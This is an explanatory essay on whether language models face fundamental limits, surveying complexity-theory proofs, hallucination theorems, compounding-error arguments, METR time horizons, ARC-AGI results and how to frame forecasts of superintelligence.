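# Is there a fundamental barrier to what language models can do? How to forecast superintelligence and robotics under wide uncertainty

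## What is a fundamental barrier, and what exactly is being forecast?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2020, LLMs have progressed from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing working software and proofs of open mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about where this will lead. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, within a few years. Others expect language models to reach a limit that more data and computing power cannot overcome.

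In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who spent years finding ways to attack machine-learning systems, described two very different outcomes that would not surprise him. Within three to five years, models might do most or all economically useful cognitive work better than human experts. Or the best models of 2030 might be only cheaper and somewhat more capable, with no upheaval. He thought neither extreme likely and expected something in between, but he argued that nobody had good grounds to rule either one out.

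In the first future, language models help improve their successors by producing better training data or writing the code, much as engineers needed each generation of computers to design the next. In the second, progress depends on ever larger spending, as the moon landings did, and slows when money, data or computing power runs short. Carlini would doubt the first future if a year or two passed and nobody had shown how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. A sign of the second would be more models like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4.

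He also gave two reasons to discount his own judgement. From roughly 2018 to 2021, even after GPT-3 came out, he had told audiences that language models were toys with no practical use, and he now said he had been wrong. The second reason was that he was due to join Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the following week.

In his later statements, he leans towards the first future. In November 2025, he wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) that he still found both outcomes plausible and did not know how to tell which was coming. By then he worked for Anthropic and said that he stood to gain from the success of language models. In February 2026, a team of AI agents under his supervision built a working compiler, and he wrote in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that he had not expected this so early in the year. The next month, on the podcast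 *Security Cryptography Whatever* (2026), he said that scaling works and looks set to keep working for the foreseeable future, though he had not wanted to believe it. He gave no new odds in any of these statements, but he seems to find an early plateau less likely than he did in 2025, though his employer sells the models in question.

### How a language model works

Training begins with text that developers have cut into tokens. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.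 Each run is called a pass. Developers usually also train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for outcomes. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an existing model hard problems and training it to do more of what it did when it got the answer right and less of what it did when it got the answer wrong. He compares this to AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. RL matters for any argument about limits because a model trained this way is no longer only imitating what people wrote. But RL needs some way to check answers, and answers are easier to check in mathematics and programming than in most kinds of work.

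A single pass performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. Chain of thought lets a model do more computation by writing intermediate steps before its answer, because each token requires another pass. Later passes also take in the earlier steps, so the chain serves as scratch paper. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to write hundreds or thousands of tokens in this way, and DeepSeek did the same with r1.

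A language model uses tools through a surrounding program called a harness. The harness finds commands in the model's output, runs them (for example, a web search or a piece of code) and adds the results to the text. A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is an agent. The term "LLM-based system" covers the model together with its written reasoning, tools, memory and copies of itself.

Carlini's compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions, shows how much more such a system can do than one pass. He ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in a loop that opened a new session when the last one ended. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept progress notes in files. They claimed tasks by writing lock files to avoid duplicating work, and used a large set of tests to check whether a change had worked. After two weeks,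 nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

The agents also reached a limit. New features kept breaking old ones, and one component that Linux needs at start-up came out at over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte maximum, so the agents used GCC, an existing compiler, for that part. The limit had already risen with newer models, since earlier Opus 4 versions could barely produce a functioning compiler. Sometimes the harness limits a system's performance. On the podcast, Carlini recalled that Opus 4.5 had scored about 40% on a science benchmark in the harness its testers had built, and about 92% when he swapped in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

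A result about one pass therefore does not apply to a system without further argument. Systems have their own limits. Carlini noted in 2025 that models could handle only a few hundred thousand tokens at a time, and dismissed this as no more important than the finite memory of an ordinary computer. That seems a little hasty, because a system can have all the memory it needs and still make a small error at each step, and these errors add up over a long task.

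There are already newer examples than the compiler. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026) that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than two weeks after OpenAI began training it. A system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence around an unreleased Anthropic model then proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the proof was complete on the third day of the run and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. Mowshowitz also cites Ruben Bloom, a software developer who took part in an earlier study that found little benefit from AI and who now reports working 10 to 50 times faster on some projects. According to Mowshowitz's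 newsletter *thezvi* (2026), the research organisation METR, which ran that study, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures come close to the sign that Carlini had asked for, although all of these examples involve work done on a computer.

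### Three claims about limits

People who say language models will hit a wall may mean that there is a fundamental barrier, that there is a practical one, or that the field needs a new idea. These claims lead to different forecasts.

A fundamental barrier is a limit that no amount of data, compute or engineering within the current approach can pass. Carlini gives the example of trying to reach the moon. A taller tower gets closer and a hot-air balloon gets closer still, but neither can get there. The base of a tower has to carry everything above it, and a balloon rises only while it is less dense than the surrounding air, which runs out long before the moon. Anyone who knew this physics could have predicted the limit. Carlini argues that nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Critics have instead named things they expect models never to do, and he asks anyone who makes such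 a prediction to write it down beforehand and to concede if a model proves it wrong.

He believes in a barrier himself. He wrote that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential improvement, that he has no idea what it is, and that his only evidence is that things tend to go wrong when people scale them up enormously. He was also unsure who bears the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do anything owes an argument, but once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, someone who denies that it will hold for three more may owe one too. The lack of a known law against further progress does not show that progress will continue, and a hunch that there is a barrier somewhere is little evidence of whether it lies below or above human ability.

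A practical barrier is one of cost, supply, time or missing engineering, and it can be overcome with enough money or work. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a parable by the writer Maciej Cegłowski about the years before the Boeing 747, when airliners had improved for so long that people expected them to keep getting faster, and Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic one. Supersonic travel was physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but the economics never worked for most travellers, and airliners today are no faster than they were then. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, makes a similar claim about AI when he predicts, in Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026), "a lot of bottlenecks on intelligence that will take years to solve". Such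 bottlenecks would delay the forecast date for a capability but wouldn't rule the capability out.

A separate claim is that the present approach will not reach superintelligence, but an approach based on a new idea would. Vacuum tubes faced a fundamental barrier, since no engineer could have packed a million of them into a square inch, but computers got past it once somebody invented the transistor. Similarly, people were saying in late 2024 that language models had levelled off at about GPT-4, and then RL produced the reasoning models. Whether RL is a new idea or more of the same approach is partly a question of labels, and some disputes about whether "LLMs" will reach superintelligence are about that label. A forecast of dates depends more on how long the missing idea would take to find, and AI systems are now helping to look for it.

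Arguments about limits often mix practical barriers with fundamental ones. In *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic* (2026), Alberto Romero argues that every exponential eventually meets a binding constraint. His examples range from the supply of sand for making chips, which is a practical barrier, to the finite size of the observable universe, which is a fundamental one. He reports that the industry replies that a new S-shaped curve can start where an old one flattens, which amounts to a bet on new ideas. Romero is right that growth must stop somewhere, but it could stop far above the level of the best human experts.

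### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a forecast of when a particular milestone will arrive, and much confusion comes from not stating the milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the first two terms below.

| Milestone | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Whether it is any good at law, medicine or plumbing |
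| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | How large the margin is |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Whether it can do anything with its hands |
| General-purpose robot | A robot can do most manual tasks in unfamiliar places without retraining for each one | Whether it is cleverer than an ordinary worker |

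Two people may expect the same sequence of events even if one says 2028 and the other says 2045, because the first may mean an SAR and the second a general-purpose robot. Real disagreement starts with how one milestone leads to the next. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because it would be put to work on building better AI. Someone who doubts that link could accept an early date for an SAR and a late one for TED-AI. Forecasts also depend on conditions. In forecasting an SAR, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

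Other forecasters use different thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, forecasts AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for walking into the cloud, even though they won't be able to say which step took them into it.

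Since nobody can measure these milestones directly, forecasters use two substitutes. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, at a 50% success rate. A reader commenting on *AI 157 Burn the Boats* (2026) pointed out that METR's own staff had called the measurement noisy. The figure measures human working time, not how long the AI runs. It is lower at an 80% success rate, the version Kirgis (2026) presents in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*. The second substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number.

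A single date is a poor summary of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster divides 100 percentage points among possible years of arrival: 5 on the first year from now, then 10, 14, 9, 7 and 6 on the next five, 39 spread in shrinking amounts over the years up to year 30, and the last 10 on "later or never". The mode, or most likely single year, is year 3, but the chance of arrival by then is only 29%. The median, the point by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in year 6. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point in year 2 to the 90% point in year 30, which still leaves a 20% chance that the outcome falls outside it. The distribution is skewed right, with a steep side near the present and a long tail into the future, because an arrival can be decades away but cannot be earlier than today.

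Ord finds this shape in many experts' forecasts. He adds that people with the same distribution can appear to disagree when one stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both statements are true of his own forecast. Most people's intervals are probably too narrow, as Carlini concluded in *AI forecasting retrospective* (February 2025). He had asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI, although it was still too early to grade their answers.

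Each claim about limits changes the forecast differently. A forecaster who believes in a fundamental barrier moves some probability to "never by this route". One who believes in a practical barrier moves it to later years. One who thinks the field needs a new idea spreads it over however long the search might take, keeping a little near the present in case someone finds the idea soon.

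## Do mathematical proofs set a ceiling on what language models can do?

A proof would be the best evidence for a fundamental barrier. Theorists have proved that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, and that no model can be right about everything. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of language models, also argues from simple arithmetic that small errors multiply until any long task fails. Each argument holds under its own assumptions, but a working system usually breaks one of them by writing out its reasoning, checking its answers or correcting its mistakes. The limits that remain are mostly cost and reliability.

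### How much a model can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process every token of their input at once through a fixed stack of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that this design limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. The proof compares a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn several bits into one. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Such a circuit can reproduce anything a transformer does in one pass, so one pass cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰.

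The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In real models, precision doesn't grow at all. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, a thousand times. Anyone can work out the final order by following the swaps one by one. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can do this for lists of swaps of every length, because there seems to be no way to carry out a long series of swaps in a fixed number of parallel stages. If they are right, one pass of a transformer can't do it either. They believe the same about solving large systems of linear equations.

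Nobody has proved these beliefs. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that TC⁰ might even contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model might manage twenty swaps in one pass and fail at two thousand. Most importantly, Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

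A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest order. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much such written steps add to what a model can compute. The table combines its results with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for an input of n tokens.

| Steps the model may write | What a transformer can then compute |
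|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
| About n | The cup problem, and anything else that takes one reading and a fixed amount of memory |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The last row is based on a construction in which the tokens record every action of an imaginary computer with an endless tape. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the machine's earlier movements, finds the last step at which the machine was in that position, and looks up what it wrote there. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) covers the cases between the table's rows, proving that even a small increase in the number of steps lets a transformer solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

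Experiments agree with the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers on the same kind of problem as the cups. The models got every answer right at every length when they could write out a chain, and fell to chance when it was erased. Open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, also dropped back to the baseline without their chains.

The theorems about chain of thought show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s is in TC⁰, so a single pass could in principle solve it, yet transformers consistently fail to learn it on long strings unless they can write out steps. This gap between what a network can represent and what it learns seems to matter more in practice than the boundary of TC⁰.

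Written steps also cost money, and theorists have begun to prove how many a model needs. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part that fetches information from other tokens, looks at only one position at a time. They proved that the even-or-odd problem, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network all need a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length. When they trained real transformers on the even-or-odd problem, the models succeeded when the chain kept at least about every third step and failed when it was shorter.

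Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reached a similar bound from a different assumption, that only limited information can flow from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. For three problems, including whether a string has more 1s than 0s, they constructed pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step if its chain of reasoning is too short. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, and a tight limit on reasoning tokens made its answers much worse.

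Because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, the total computation grows at least with the square of the input's length. An input ten times as long takes at least a hundred times as much computation. This practical barrier is easy to avoid for some tasks. A system with tools, for example, can count the 1s with a line of code. A harder limit, noted by Tomlinson and colleagues, is that no chain of polynomial length can solve the hardest problems in NP, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, unless P = NP. But this limit applies to every ordinary computer, and human experts have no known way around it either.

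### Errors that training cannot remove

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can avoid hallucinating altogether. They treat both the model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, and count any disagreement between the two as a hallucination. No model can learn every computable truth, because they can list all possible models and construct a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong about something.

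The argument uses very little that is specific to language models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contains a stronger version, in which a single made-up set of correct answers makes every model fail on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data. The result would also apply to a human expert if a computer could in principle reproduce the expert's answers. Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but a random whole number below a billion is almost never one of them. The theorem rules out a model that is never wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate for the questions people actually ask.

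Statistical arguments apply more closely to real models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on the error rate, even under ideal conditions, of a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things are true. The errors involve arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from a pattern if it has rarely seen them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to the problem of telling true statements from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model is expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong immediately after that training. More data helps with a given fact, but the text will always barely mention some people.

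A language model could answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, which is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability c of being right averages c − 3(1 − c) points. This is positive only if c is above 75%, so a model trained for the best score would abstain below that level. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, which also pushes training toward guessing. This particular limit isn't fundamental, because it comes from how people grade models, and they could change the grading.

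A model that abstains whenever it might be wrong has to leave many questions unanswered. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a related result in an abstract model of language generation. Some collections of languages are impossible to generate with only finitely many errors, but possible if the algorithm may keep making errors at a certain rate. Allowing a higher rate makes more collections possible, but some remain impossible whatever the rate.

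An error rate measures how often a model's answers are wrong, while a ceiling on capability would mean that the model can't solve some problems however often it tries. The difference is large when someone can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand independent attempts, and a program such as Lean rejects all the wrong ones. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is over 99%. Checking helps much less with a legal opinion or a business plan because nobody has a program that can reject the bad ones, so unavoidable error is a more serious obstacle in those fields than in mathematics.

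More recently, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) claim in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that models have an error floor that scaling cannot remove. They treat a prompt as a channel of limited capacity. If there are more distinct tasks than the channel can tell apart, two tasks that need different answers will look the same to the model, and it must get at least one wrong. That is true, but a human contractor with the same ambiguous instructions would do no better without asking a question or visiting the site. Mguni and colleagues suggest using images and external memory to supply the missing information, so their result applies to prompting alone, not to systems that can look things up.

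### Do small errors doom long tasks?

In a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", LeCun argued that a model that produces its answer piece by piece has some chance of going wrong at each piece. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The model can therefore complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s.

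| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

The table can support the opposite conclusion just as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of short questions but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. A model's chance of success can fall exponentially as a task goes on, while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially from one model to the next, provided that the error rate keeps falling.

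The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave in practice, using a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

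The failure rate also rose as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula implies. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers showed this by planting wrong answers in the conversation record, and found that larger models were no less susceptible. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

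Reasoning also helped when the models had to add up many words in a single turn. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words without it. GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one in every 9,750 steps. Sinha and colleagues present these as findings about the models of 2025, not inherent properties of transformers, and warn that success on such a simple task does not guarantee success on real ones.

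Error correction changes the arithmetic much more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The system gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, together with the general strategy and the current position. For every move, it collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted because these were more often wrong.

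If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree on one alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With p at 99% and a required lead of three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a million, which would give a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

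This refutes the claim that a model with imperfect steps can never finish a very long task. It doesn't show that voting would work for research or management. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, every step had one right answer, and the errors were mostly independent, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from a majority vote over answers to a whole batch of additions. Most real projects have no agreed list of steps to vote on, and rely on tests, reviewers and people rethinking their work to catch errors. Carlini's compiler agents, for example, used a test suite.

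### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord turned the compounding argument into a prediction about real tasks by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, somewhat more than the factor of three that Ord's model implies.

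Claude Opus 4.5 fitted a constant failure rate much worse. In December 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would then put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's fitted curve put it at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At a constant failure rate, the model would have succeeded on about 94% of 27-minute tasks. Part of the discrepancy may be noise. METR (2026) gives an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes around the original 50% estimate, and moved the estimate to 320 minutes when it enlarged its set of tasks.

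In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that adds a second parameter, k, for how the rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so both seemed less likely to fail the further they got. Even with k = 0.6, the analysis would predict that Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes, and Ord said the model's results puzzled him.

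Ord had raised another explanation for an apparently falling failure rate in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on about 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then imply under 4% success at ten hours, but the true figure is 25%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task.

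Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent's failure rate is constant, falling or rising during a task, because differences between tasks can make all three produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish them. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls, two successes at the one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in the older version of the data, the results pointed to a rising rate, though he could not tell whether failure becomes more likely during a task or human working time is a poor measure of difficulty.

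Success rates vary widely even among tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always solves about a third of the tasks near that length, always fails another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. An agent that slipped at random, at the same rate on every task, would get mixed results on nearly all of them. Many failures therefore look like gaps in particular abilities. Better training can fill these gaps one by one, which weakens the case that length itself is the obstacle.

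Very high reliability is harder to predict. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, and a falling rate with k = 0.6 at about 15 seconds. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can differ by a factor of 20 at this level. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Forecasts of when AI could work unsupervised in jobs where a 1% failure rate is too high should therefore be much wider than forecasts of the 50% horizon.

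## Have past predictions of what language models could never do held up?

No proof rules out much better systems, so most people who believe in a barrier rely on a judgement that language models will never do some particular thing. Some of these judgements are now old enough to check. In March 2025, Carlini listed four common ones: models can't generalise from a small amount of data, can't produce anything better than their training data, can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, and can't generate new knowledge. He thought the first three were already partly wrong. Around 2021, he himself had been fairly sure that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or form any internal model of the world.

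By December 2026, none of his four predictions had held up as written. They failed in different ways, and some of the failures are more informative than others.

### Learning from a few examples

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Making language models larger barely raised their scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% by reasoning at length, or 87.5% with far more computation.

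The foundation released a harder version in March 2025, and the best models have now nearly solved that too. But the foundation doubts that these scores measure only learning from a few examples. The hidden test puzzles resemble the public ones, so a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

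ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based video games that are new to the player, who gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that abandoned correct guesses or kept wrong ones. Scores soon rose, according to figures in ARC Prize's *Results*.

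| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest GPT-6 model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. With the second harness and the highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI learned to finish the games. The model's notes also described how each game worked in compact rules,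 which is hard to reconcile with Carlini's old belief that next-token predictors would never form a model of the world.

The table gives some reason for caution. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the games, so a high score on one unfamiliar-looking task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on another. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the new scores as proof of general intelligence.

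### Doing better than the training data

A language model can surpass the people it imitates, at least in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, who are weak amateurs, yet it played at a level of about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move.

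This happens because weak players make different mistakes. If most of them find the right move in a position and the rest choose different bad ones, the most probable move is usually the right one. The model in effect takes a vote among the players, and so plays better than any one of them. The effect disappeared when the researchers used games by players rated up to 1,500, whose play was less varied. A vote can't produce an idea that none of the voters had, so the experiment refutes the strict form of the prediction but doesn't show how far a model could go beyond its data. RL is a more promising way to go beyond the data, since it doesn't depend on imitation.

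### Reasoning beyond a fixed depth

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It was right 59% of the time for two three-digit numbers and 4% for two four-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned the procedure.

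The formal results on chain of thought explain why a model without written steps struggles here, but not why the version that wrote out its steps also failed. That version had copied worked examples. Critics later turned to models trained with RL to reason.

The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty, including the Towers of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy fell to zero. As the models approached that point, they reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, was most struck that models did no better at the Towers of Hanoi when given the algorithm.

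Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude Opus and partly as a joke. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the models had lost marks for failing them. He also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they did well.

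He was right about the river crossing but only half right about the token limit. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which would need only about 10,000. The reply also didn't address Apple's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage the 31 moves of a five-disk tower but not the 11 moves of a river crossing with three pairs. This suggests that familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the length of the solution.

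The Apple study found a weakness in the models of early 2025, but not a fixed depth beyond which language models must fail. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues built a voting system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, though they supplied the strategy.

### Producing new knowledge

Carlini thought that producing new knowledge might be the last barrier, and that new knowledge was hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. Mathematics is the clearest test, because a proof of something nobody could prove before is new by any ordinary standard, and a program such as Lean can check that the proof is correct.

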